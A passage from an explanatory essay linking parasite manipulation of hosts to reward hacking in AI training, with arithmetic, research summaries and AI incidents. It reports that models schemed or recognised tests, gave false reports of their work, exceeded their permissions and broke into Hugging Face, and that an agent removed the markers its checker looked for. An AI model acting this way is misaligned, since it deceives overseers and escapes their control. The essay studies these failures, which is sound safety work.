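As with other hijacks, Del Giudice expects no new defence to evolve when infection is rare, when it does little harm to reproduction, or when the defence itself would do too much harm. Worker ants may be especially poorly defended, because most of them never reproduce. Suppose a parasite that doesn't spread within the nest makes one worker in 1,000 climb a plant, where a bird eats it. The colony loses 0.1 per cent of its workers, so a defence that made every worker 0.2 per cent less productive would do more harm than the parasite. This may help explain why so many famous cases of manipulation involve ants.

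Body size also affects how easily a parasite can manipulate its host. Insects have little energy to spare for duplicate circuits, and their small neurons are noisy, which makes complex signals less reliable. A few command neurons often control a whole sequence of behaviour. Del Giudice argues that large, warm-blooded animals can support several layers of protection, and that this is partly why nobody has documented such elaborate manipulation in them.

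Hafer-Hahmann's analysis is a limited test of this idea. If larger hosts were better defended, parasites should affect them less, but she found no clear relationship between host size and the strength of manipulation. Most of the hosts were arthropods such as crustaceans, so we can learn little from the result about how they compare with large mammals. Her sample also contained only parasites that researchers had already chosen to study, and they would probably not study manipulation in a host with a perfect defence.

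### Defences or by-products?

Almost every defence on Del Giudice's list has another explanation. Pulses carry more information than a steady level and are less vulnerable to noise. Spare circuits help an animal survive a head injury, and feedback corrects ordinary disturbances. Del Giudice presents the defences as candidates for research and does not claim to have shown that any of them evolved to stop parasites.

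Slate Star Codex's *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working*, a review of Del Giudice's paper, raises a stronger objection. Amphetamines reliably raise dopamine and antipsychotics reliably block its effects, although the dopamine system should be among those most in need of protection. Corticosteroids suppress the immune system just as easily. The bow-tie argument could explain this, since it predicts that shared chemicals will remain vulnerable. But if the theory treats well-protected signals as evidence of past attacks and poorly protected ones as evidence of unavoidable trade-offs, it can explain almost anything, so it needs to predict in advance which signals will be protected.

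Researchers also disagree about how much of the apparent manipulation is real. *Zombies without puppeteers* (2026) discusses paper wasps that desert their nests when infected by a parasitic insect. This may help the parasite to mate or spread, but the wasps might leave because of injury or an immune response, without any signal from the parasite. The host would then have no signal to block, and could defend itself only by changing how it responds to being ill.

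In an experiment published in 2024, researchers used a laser to kill a manipulative parasite inside its living host, and the host partly returned to normal (*Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*). At least some of the changes therefore depended on the living parasite rather than on permanent damage. This doesn't show that the parasite was sending a specialised signal, since a live parasite also keeps provoking the immune system.

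The most direct test would be to breed hosts with short generations alongside a manipulative parasite. If the theory is right, the hosts should become harder to manipulate even when just as many are infected. The infection rate matters because hosts can also evolve to kill the parasite, which would protect their behaviour without any change to the brain.

### Are people manipulated?

There is no established case of a parasite that evolved to manipulate human behaviour, apart from simple symptoms such as coughing. Large predators now eat very few people, so a parasite would gain little by making us easier to catch. Some studies link *Toxoplasma* infection to risk-taking, aggression or self-harm, but the findings are scattered and often inconsistent. Del Giudice thinks any real effects are probably side effects of what the parasite does in rodents.

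Rabies is the main problem for the idea that human brains are too complex for parasites to manipulate. The virus causes agitation, heavy salivation and fear of water in people, much as it does in other animals. People almost never pass rabies to each other, so these symptoms don't help it spread among us and probably didn't evolve for that purpose. But they show that a virus with only five genes can produce a coordinated change in human behaviour.

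## Which parts of AI training correspond to natural selection, and which to reward?

Natural selection acts against a hijack only if the victims leave fewer offspring. Whether AI training could produce defences in the same way depends on which part of it corresponds to reproduction. It could be the training reward, which determines what behaviour the network keeps. It could also be the developers' choice of which finished models to release, in which case the training reward is more like dopamine. Under either comparison, training on a flawed reward strengthens any rewarded hack that the model tries, so pressure against the hack has to come from the developers.

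### Two mappings

If reward corresponds to fitness, then patterns inside the network correspond to gene variants. A pattern that leads to more reward gains influence over what the network does, much as a gene variant becomes more common when its carriers leave more offspring. A reward hack is then an adaptation, like a cuckoo's egg that matches its host's. Hacks should spread wherever the model finds them and they get more reward than doing the task as intended. Training shouldn't produce any defence against them, because a pattern that made the model avoid such a hack would lead to less reward.

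If reward corresponds to dopamine, a training run is like an animal's lifetime, an inner loop in which the network learns from reward. The reward function and the training tasks are like the reward system an animal inherits. Developers play the role of natural selection in the outer loop when they compare runs, fix rewards that models have exploited, and choose which models to release. A hack should grow within a run, as a drug habit grows within a life, but developers may remove the set-ups that produce it. Like natural selection, they should do this most reliably when the hack is common and does obvious harm.

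| | Reward as fitness | Reward as dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Gene variant | A pattern in the network | A reward function or a set of training tasks |
| Natural selection | The updates to the network's weights | The developers' choices |
| Reward hack | A successful adaptation | A drug habit |
| What works against the hack | A change in the reward | Developers who notice the harm |

The dopamine comparison has a mechanical basis. Many training methods subtract the average reward from each reward, so the network learns from how far each reward is above or below average. This difference is close to the prediction error that dopamine neurons seem to signal.

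But an animal's habits die with it, whereas developers can train a new model on text that an older one wrote. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) likens this to human culture, through which people pass on part of what they learn. A hack could spread this way even if developers never released the model that first learned it.

### How an update strengthens a hack

When an animal takes a drug, learning and natural selection can push in opposite directions. Each dose strengthens the habit, but if the habit leaves the animal with fewer offspring, the gene variants that made the animal vulnerable become rarer. In reinforcement learning, a reward hack earns reward, so the weight update strengthens it.

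The simplest version of this update is the policy-gradient rule:

change in weights = α × G × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log π is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. G is the return, the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The rule makes each action the model takes more likely, in proportion to the reward that follows.

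Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, defines the return as the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.81 to the return. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of a task, so every action gets the same credit, including any that fooled the scorer.

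Suppose a coding model can exploit a faulty test for a reward of 1.0, while honest work earns an average of 0.8. At first it hacks 1 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.802. The hack beats this average by 0.198, and honest work falls short of it by 0.002. In a version of the rule called the natural policy gradient, which corrects for how rarely the model takes an action, the logarithm of the odds of hacking rises at each update by

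α × (1.0 − 0.8)

With α set to 0.1, this is 0.02, so the odds grow by about 2 per cent per update. Going from 1 per cent to 50 per cent is again a 99-fold rise in the odds, which takes ln 99 ÷ 0.02, or about 230 updates. After another 230 updates, the model hacks 99 per cent of the time.

The best argument for treating reward as fitness is that the earlier calculation of how a defence spreads through a population used the same arithmetic. But here the variant that spreads is harmful. Once the model hacks half the time, the share of honest work has fallen from 99 to 50 per cent, but the average reward has risen from 0.802 to 0.9, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was improving.

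The speed depends on the method. If a single weight controls the choice and the rule doesn't correct for rarity, training at the same learning rate takes about 5,400 updates, because the model seldom tries the hack early on. A hack that the model never tries gets no reinforcement. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think that many current models finish training without learning some hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them.

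Developers can make the hack rarer by changing the reward. If a monitor detects the hack more than a fifth of the time and gives it a score of 0 when it does, honest work scores higher on average. A different hack that the monitor misses would still become more common.

### What choosing among runs can undo

Developers can also choose among finished models with a held-out test, a measure of performance that was not part of the training reward. If the test catches 90 per cent of models that hack and passes every honest one, how much it helps depends on how many training runs produced an honest model.

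| Runs that learn to hack | Hacking models that pass, per 1,000 runs | Honest models that pass | Share of passing models that hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 800 | 2% |
| 60% | 60 | 400 | 13% |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

When nearly every training run learns to hack the reward, even a good test leaves developers few models that don't. Natural selection has the same problem when no useful mutation has occurred. Unlike natural selection, developers can read what the model did, work out which flaw in the reward it exploited, and fix that flaw before the next run.

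Choosing among training runs also provides little information. Picking the best of 16 models gives at most four bits, as much as four yes-or-no answers. That may be enough to avoid one obvious fault, but it can't specify good behaviour in thousands of situations.

A test also favours whatever it fails to detect. Suppose 500 models hack openly and 50 hack in a way that is hard to spot. If the test catches 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, 50 open hackers and 45 concealed ones pass. Concealed hackers were 9 per cent of the hacking models before the test and are 47 per cent after it. Warblers have a similar effect on cuckoos when they reject only the eggs that match their own badly.

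The test becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that developers may end up training on something very close to the test, so that the model learns to behave well in tests or to recognise them. They think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### Different motives, same reward

An AI might exploit a faulty test for any of several reasons and get the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model is meant to predict which of those reasons will survive training. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the network that affects what the AI does. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. Training selects a pattern by increasing its influence.

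Mallen and Shlegeris draw a diagram of causes and effects to work out which patterns will gain influence. In their example, a coding agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how highly a second network rates it. These two scores add up to the reward, and the reward determines which patterns influence the model after release. That influence has further effects on the world. They call a pattern fit if the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected.

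They identify three families of motivation that fit this kind of training equally well. They use "motivation" to mean a summary of what the AI tends to aim for, without assuming that anything inside it resembles a human desire.

| Motivation | Why it earns full reward in training | What the model might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking: the model aims for reward, or for influence over the released model, as an end in itself | Earning reward is the aim or the means to it | Act as though training were still going on |
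| Scheming: the model aims for a later result, such as making paperclips for years to come | It must earn reward to have influence later | Try to gain long-term power |
| A kludge: the model has many narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the scorer | Each aim pays in the tasks where it applies | Depends on the aims, and may differ little from its behaviour in training |

Doing what the developers intended is missing from the table because it gets less reward whenever a hack would score higher. That behavior can still survive, since training rarely pushes a model all the way to the highest possible reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their method to updating a prior belief, because the result depends on both the fit to training and what the network was likely to learn anyway. Current models still behave much like the human text they first learned to imitate.

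Other considerations conflict. A single goal that covers every task may be simpler to represent than a kludge. Far more goals lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking, but a schemer has to do extra reasoning about how earning reward now will help it later, and training may remove reasoning that doesn't affect the score.

A fourth possibility, called the wireheader, is the closest match to an animal with a drug habit. Such a model would aim for patterns in its own internal activity that training had tied to success, as a person may aim to feel happy, and it would choose to enter Nozick's experience machine.

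Developers can try to distinguish these motives with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that aims only for immediate reward should accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to remove that tendency. A model that aims to influence the released version should refuse, and so should a competent schemer. Redwood Research therefore warns that selecting against models that accept may leave developers with models that are harder to detect. A reward-seeking model may also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer.

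Mallen has since cautioned that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, which may be the main influence on what advanced AI systems aim for. Much of what people want comes from culture, and AI systems that share memories and communicate with each other may also change after training ends. The model is probably most useful for systems whose behaviour still comes mainly from their training.

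### A model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because of how it behaved in tests (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse at being honest with users and at staying within its permissions. It wasn't always truthful about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

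A reward for finishing tasks could strengthen both faults if the scorer sometimes accepted a false report or ignored how the model got its result. A test before release can't show whether this happened, because it measures the model's behavior, not what caused it.

OpenAI had also intervened earlier in the process. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August after setting stricter requirements for the training environment. It also introduced an alignment test that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it. These measures change both the conditions in which models learn and which models survive.

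When a model passes a safety test, the result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident as the basis for a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and that the later GPT-6 Astra never did. But Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being tested, so it may have behaved well in order to pass. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at staying within its authority, which suggests that the improvement was at least fragile.

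Withholding a model also achieves less than the death of an animal without offspring, because the reward function and tasks that produced the model remain available. Unless somebody changes the reward function or tasks, the next model may learn the same habits. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer. On 17 November, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later Astra model.

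Competition makes this kind of selection harder to sustain. Redwood Research argues that if training keeps producing models with visible faults, a company must either release one anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its rivals. OpenAI accepted a delay in this case, but a company further behind might not.

### The dispute over evolution as an analogy

Many arguments about AI risk start from the fact that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Training an AI for one goal might likewise produce a system that pursues another. Some researchers add that an AI's abilities could improve suddenly while its good behaviour fails to keep up. They call this the sharp left turn.

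Pope rejects the comparison because evolution, unlike AI training, leaves most learning to individual brains. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the population's genes. Death then erases whatever the person learned but didn't pass on. Human abilities rose quickly once culture preserved more of that learning. AI developers put most of their computing power into the training run, so Pope sees no comparable loss of learning that an AI could stop and thereby improve suddenly.

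He also objects to describing modern people as if evolution had trained them in one environment and deployed them in another. A person's brain learns from reward throughout life, so a hunter-gatherer and a city dweller are more like two separate training runs of the same system. On this view, someone who becomes addicted to heroin has been trained further by a reward system that heroin exploits. This account supports the comparison between reward and dopamine, and makes drug addiction a better guide to reward hacking than the long-term effects of contraception.

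Pope's argument is more reassuring about the sharp left turn than about hacking. Developers can choose the reward directly and stop a run that is going wrong, which natural selection can't do for an animal. But the coding model in the earlier example needs only a flawed test and a few hundred updates to learn a hack, with no outer loop.

Another objection is that reproduction was never a fixed target. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a particular time, and the favoured trait can change, as it did with the immune gene *TYK2*. People still pursue food, sex and company, as selection shaped them to, so on this view they have changed less than the contraception argument implies.

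Reward in AI training is similar, because it determines how strongly an update reinforces an action, and the network need not represent reward as a goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It had learned a behaviour that used to earn reward, without learning to seek the cheese.

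Critics reply that this is what worries them. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible could donate to sperm banks and might have hundreds of children, yet hardly any men try. People understand what natural selection favours and mostly ignore it. If AI systems understood what humans want and mostly ignored it, the consistency of their behaviour with their training would be little comfort.

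Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues instead that humans are a success by evolution's standard. Humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. Cannell argues that if intelligence tended to turn animals against reproduction, we might expect to find the remains of clever species that died out as a result, and we don't. He concedes that nobody would be here to ask the question if our species had failed in this way.

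Cannell's critics answer that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total number of offspring. Suppose a variant gives its carriers 5 per cent more offspring than everyone else, but reduces everyone's offspring by 30 per cent once the whole population has it. The variant still spreads, and the population ends up with about a quarter fewer offspring than before (1.05 × 0.7 = 0.735). Cannell replies that competition between groups and species works against such genes, but the critics point out that most selection happens within a species.

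The critics' point also applies to AI training. A hack spreads if it scores higher than the model's other behaviour, even if it makes the model less useful. Selection between groups, here between models, could oppose the hack only if developers or their customers noticed that the model had become less useful and chose another.

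## Do artificially evolved agents and reward functions resist hijacking?

In computer experiments, researchers can run both the learning loop and the selection loop. Agents learn from a reward within a run, and a search then keeps the rewards or agents that do best by a separate measure. Such searches have eliminated rewards that distracted agents from food, because the distraction happened during the search. In the most direct test so far, a reward found by search did not protect agents from an exploit that appeared only afterwards. Evolving programs have also often exploited flaws in the fitness measure itself.

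### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the origin of rewards as a search problem. A researcher chooses a learning agent, a set of environments, a range of possible reward functions and a fitness measure. The agent lives a whole simulated life under each reward function, and the fitness measure scores that life. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that amounts to

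optimal reward = the reward function *r* with the highest average *F*(*h*)

Here *h* is the history of an agent's lifetime of learning from *r*, and *F* is the fitness of that history. The average is over environments and chance events within each one. The agent learns only from *r*, while the search compares reward functions only by *F*.

One candidate reward function rewards the agent for fitness itself, so the optimal one can't do worse than that, and in the researchers' experiments the best one did better. In one experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The ideal penalty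 was small, about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Some of the other reward functions rewarded drinking too heavily. They kept agents free of thirst for much longer than the best reward function did, but the agents ate too little. This is a small-scale example of hijacking. The search rejected these reward functions because the problem occurred in the environments it used and lowered fitness.

In the second experiment, food was in boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening them, so the agent already knew how to open them when food appeared. Again, some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often but eat less.

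These worlds had a fixed fitness measure, which nature lacks. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an animal's fitness depends on the rest of an evolving population, so evolution has no single reward to converge on.

Later researchers have searched far larger ranges of rewards. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), they first evolved small reward programs and later used language models to write them, but a better search still needs a way to judge whether behaviour has improved. *Habitats* (2026) describes a system that evolves many reward programs at once, trains a policy on each, and tests every policy under every reward. A reward survives only if the policy trained on it scores highest under it and also beats random behaviour. This should favour rewards that produce distinctive behaviour, but a reward that agents can earn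 with a distinctive but useless trick might also survive.

### What became of inherited goals

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated agents whose fitness emerged from survival and reproduction. The agents lived on a grid with plants, predators, walls and trees for shelter. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves and changed as the agent learned. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was and stayed the same for life. When the score rose, the agent became more likely to repeat what it had just done. Agents that ate enough reproduced, passing on their inherited networks with some mutations, but nothing they had learned.

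Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest, and those that only learned did nearly as well. Those that only evolved did much worse. Ackley and Littman suggested that evolution can find a useful goal, such as being near plants, more easily than it can find all the right movements. Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar point about mutation.

Ackley and Littman then followed one successful population for much longer, until it died out. At first, the genes that made the evaluation network score plants highly changed least, which suggests selection was preserving them. Later, the genes that made newborn agents approach plants without learning changed least, and the evaluation genes changed more freely. Once agents were born with the right behaviour, a faulty goal did them less harm, so selection maintained the goal less strictly. The cat's sweet receptor decayed for a similar reason.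 But a decayed goal could become dangerous if the world changed and the agents had to learn again.

This was a single population, and the original experiment is hard to check. Ackley and Littman gave no learning rates, code or statistical tests, as Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) note in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, stopping each trial after 2,000 steps.

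| Agents with neural networks | Average survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 |
| Evolution only | 837 |
| For comparison: random moves | 864 |

Learning and evolution together again did best, but evolution added only about 60 steps. The agent's design mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of rules, populations that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average. The trials were too short for much selection, so they can't confirm what happened to the evaluation network over many generations. Neither version of the world contained a fake plant or any other lure, so neither tested whether evolved goals resist hijacking.

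### Agents that could satisfy themselves

Chase Metoyer, a researcher at Northeastern University, tested hijacking directly in two studies published in late 2026. The first, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), tests whether a reward is safe if an agent can collect only a limited amount of it. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, it has three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slowly. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model of the hungry mouse, the satiation reward equals the fall in the agent's drive. Drive here is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

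Metoyer then gave some agents a free action that reset all three needs to zero. All the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents without the reset learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs, but agents with it did so in only 2 of 80. In a second task, the number fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

The agents gained nothing by failing. Over an episode, the intermediate drives cancel out, which leaves

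total satiation reward = drive at the start − drive at the end ≤ 0.75

Suppose each need grows by 1/160 per step. An agent that immediately presses the reset gains 0.75. Over the next 16 steps each need grows to 0.1, so the drive rises to 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 and the agent loses 0.03. Pressing again only recovers that 0.03. However often the agent presses, it can't collect more than 0.75 in total, and discounting later rewards doesn't raise this limit.

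An agent that also reaches the goal can do much better. A typical shortest route takes 17 steps, and the goal reward shrinks only slightly over that time. An agent that presses once and then takes this route earns about 1.69 before discounting. Metoyer found that the best solution beat the best possible failure in all 200 layouts checked for each task. With the reset available, an ideal agent would press it once or twice and then solve the task.

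The trained agents' behaviour stayed close to random, unlike that of Olds's rats, which pressed their pedal thousands of times an hour. In the settings where needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the reset on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less often than the 14 per cent expected from random choice among seven actions. They usually picked up the key, but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of episodes. Even so, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum satiation reward.

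Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so its needs stay low from the beginning of training. Frequent small rewards for pressing may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Nearly every run reached the goal by chance early on, but few had begun to learn how to do it again. If this is right, the reset kept agents from learning the task rather than drawing them away from a task they had mastered.

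A reward that agents could satisfy themselves was also worse than no extra reward. Under the main training settings, 11 of 20 runs solved the task with the goal reward alone. Adding the satiation reward raised this to 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

Charging the agent for each press restored the task:

| Charge per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
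|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In a simplified version of the grid, an ideal agent stops pressing once the charge exceeds about 0.011, so the recovery came at a charge above the point where pressing stops being worthwhile. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a charge of 0.1. The agents did learn more slowly at that charge than without the reset. The charge works somewhat like the nausea that nicotine causes, except that it came from the experimenter rather than from selection.

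Satiation did give some protection against a different exploit, in which the agent repeatedly drops and picks up the key. With a setting called advantage normalisation switched off, no satiation agent ended up doing this, while all 20 agents that received a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door movement did, at about 297 pick-ups per episode. With the setting on, some satiation agents also did it when their needs grew quickly, even though it reduced their reward.

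### A reward found by search

People designed the reward in the first study, and a search might have found a safer one. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tried such a search with rewards built from four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. For each event, three adjustable numbers set how much it mattered, how fully it relieved the need and how fast the need returned.

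The evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES tried 120 settings of these 12 numbers, in 12 generations of 10, and a random search tried another 120. Each candidate reward was used to train agents on two tasks, with three runs on each. A candidate's fitness was its agents' average success rate over the whole of training, known as the learning-curve area, so it scored near 1 only if they learned quickly and well. The three best candidates from each search were then tested again with new random seeds.

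The evolved reward helped on a task that was not used in the search. The area under its learning curve was 0.457, compared with 0.298 for the reward from random search and 0.004 for the task reward alone. But only 4 of 20 runs with the evolved reward fully solved the task, while all 20 did with a hand-designed reward that responded specifically to the key and the locked door. On the two tasks used in the search, Metoyer found no significant difference between the evolved reward and the one from random search.

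The searches never included a reset action. When Metoyer added one and trained new agents with the evolved reward, the area under the learning curve on the key-and-door task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The evolved reward again did worse than the task reward alone, which scored 0.286 in a separate set of runs.

This collapse was predictable from the evolved reward's weights. All four needs start at 0.5, so a reset at the start of an episode gives a reward equal to a quarter of the sum of their weights. The weights were 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, so that reward is about 0.64. The search could have produced negative weights, which would have made the reset less attractive, but the reset action didn't exist during the search, so no candidate gained anything by resisting it.

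The two studies cover only small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, mostly with the same settings, and the second study tested the reset on a single task. Together they show that a search can find a useful reward without making it resistant to tampering, but their results can't be used to estimate how often a larger system would fail this way.

### When evolution exploits the fitness measure

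An outer loop can also go wrong because its measure is flawed. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes how Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, tried to evolve walking virtual creatures by selecting those that moved forward. Evolution instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over or somersaulted. Researchers usually fix such problems by changing the measure and starting again, so many cases never appear in a paper.

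*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, first released in 2018, collects stories that Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues gathered from other researchers. In one, a system evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each program by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. One program deleted the file and produced no output, which counted as a perfect match. This is reward tampering, and it required no understanding of the test, because mutation produced the change and selection kept it because it scored well.

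Another story comes from the biologist Charles Ofria, who wanted digital organisms to evolve without reproducing any faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents did. The population's reproduction rate rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received inputs found only in the test. Ofria then made the test's inputs match those in the main environment, but some organisms evolved to use their faster methods only part of the time, so they sometimes passed by luck. His test had favoured organisms that behaved differently when tested, and developers face the same danger when they use a safety test to select models.

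People chose these anecdotes because they were surprising, so they are weak evidence of how common such exploits are. But they do show that an evolutionary algorithm can exploit a measure without any inner loop of learning.

The problem also arises with language-model agents, such as those evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. These coding agents rewrite their own program code, including their tools and instructions, while the underlying language model stays fixed. Each new version takes a coding test, and working versions join an archive from which later ones descend. The success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

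Some agents reported running tests they had never run. The researchers tried to select against this with a checker that looked for special markers in the record of each agent's tool use. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, although its instructions forbade this. Selection on the score alone would have kept this agent, but the researchers caught it because they could read every change in its ancestry.

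### Do evolution strategies hack less than reinforcement learning?

Some researchers have suggested that one evolutionary method is less prone to hacking. Evolution strategies make a set of copies of a model, add small random changes to each copy's weights, and score the results. The model then moves towards the changes that scored well:

change in weights = α × average of (score × random change)

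In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues used this method, with only 30 copies at a time, to tune language models with billions of weights. In one experiment they compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, for training a seven-billion-weight model called Qwen2.5 to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so short nonsense could also score well.

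GRPO sometimes produced such nonsense unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Evolution strategies didn't, even without a penalty, and reached similar scores for conciseness. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because evolution strategies improve many slightly different models together rather than a single one, which may be harder to do by hacking.

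Evolution strategies would protect only against fragile hacks, which small changes to the weights often break. Suppose honest behaviour scores 0.8 and survives such changes. A hack scores 1.0, but only half of the altered copies still perform it, and the rest score 0. The hack averages 0.5 across the copies, so selection favours honest behaviour. If 90 per cent of the copies keep the hack, it averages 0.9 and selection favours it instead. Evolution strategies would not prevent the hack used by Sims's tall creatures, which would still fall forward after most small mutations.

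The evidence is also limited. The conciseness experiment used two prompts for training and eight for testing, with one obvious hack, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the comparison. Evolution strategies may also make language models forget more of their earlier abilities than GRPO does, as Immanuel Abdi and colleagues reported in 2026.

### Including the exploit in the search

Metoyer recommends including expected exploits, such as the reset, in the environments used to select a reward, but did not test this. No published experiment seems to have searched for a reward in an environment that allows tampering and then measured how well the selected reward resists it.

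A few experiments come close to testing this. In Singh and colleagues' search, agents could drink too much, and the search eliminated rewards that led them to do so. In Salathé and Soyer's simulations, some hosts evolved resistance to parasites that were present throughout, though the parasites attacked protein networks rather than a reward system. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes simulated animals whose rewards evolved in a world that could include poor or poisonous food. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, as we would expect if getting the reward for those foods wrong does little harm.

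Metoyer's figures give a rough idea of how often the reset would have to appear. If it were available in a fraction *q* of the training runs on the key-and-door task, the evolved reward's average score would be

0.829 × (1 − *q*) + 0.136 × *q*

The task reward alone scores 0.286 whether or not the reset is available, because it includes no needs that could be reset. It would therefore outscore the evolved reward only if the reset appeared in more than 78 per cent of runs. If the search also found a resistant reward that scored 0.80 in every run, that reward would outscore the evolved one once the reset appeared in more than about 4 per cent of runs. As with defences in animals, the outcome depends both on exposure and on whether mutation or search can produce a good defence that does little harm.

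Such a defence might be narrow. If the four weights added up to zero, resetting all the needs at the start of an episode would earn no reward, but resetting only the needs with positive weights still would. A convincing experiment would therefore have to select reward functions while one exploit is available and test them on another. Lehman suggests using evolution to generate a wide variety of situations that expose hidden flaws in a trained system, which could provide such tests.

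## When does the training of language models strengthen reward hacking?

A language model can write almost anything, so it has many more ways to exploit a flawed reward than an agent with seven actions in a grid world. Training strengthens a hack when the model tries it, the hack earns more reward than the model's other attempts, and no penalty outweighs the gain. Researchers have seen this with rewards based on predicted human preferences, checklists, simple games and the model's own grades. They disagree about whether learning to hack also makes a model misbehave in other ways.

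### Finding the hack

Suppose a training run includes 100,000 attempts. If the untrained model would use a certain hack once in 10,000 attempts, the hack is almost certain to turn up. If the model would use it once in a million, the chance is about 10 per cent.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) show that whether training strengthens reward hacking depends heavily on whether the model finds the hack. They trained four open models on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. Before this training, the models read thousands of made-up documents describing the loopholes. The two Olmo models learned to exploit the tests, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. When the instructions for each problem also described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack. The tests and rewards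 were the same, so the description probably helped the GPT-OSS models find hacks they would otherwise have missed.

### Reward models and the rise and fall of quality

Many language models learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then raises the scores the reward model gives to the language model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training raises these scores too far.

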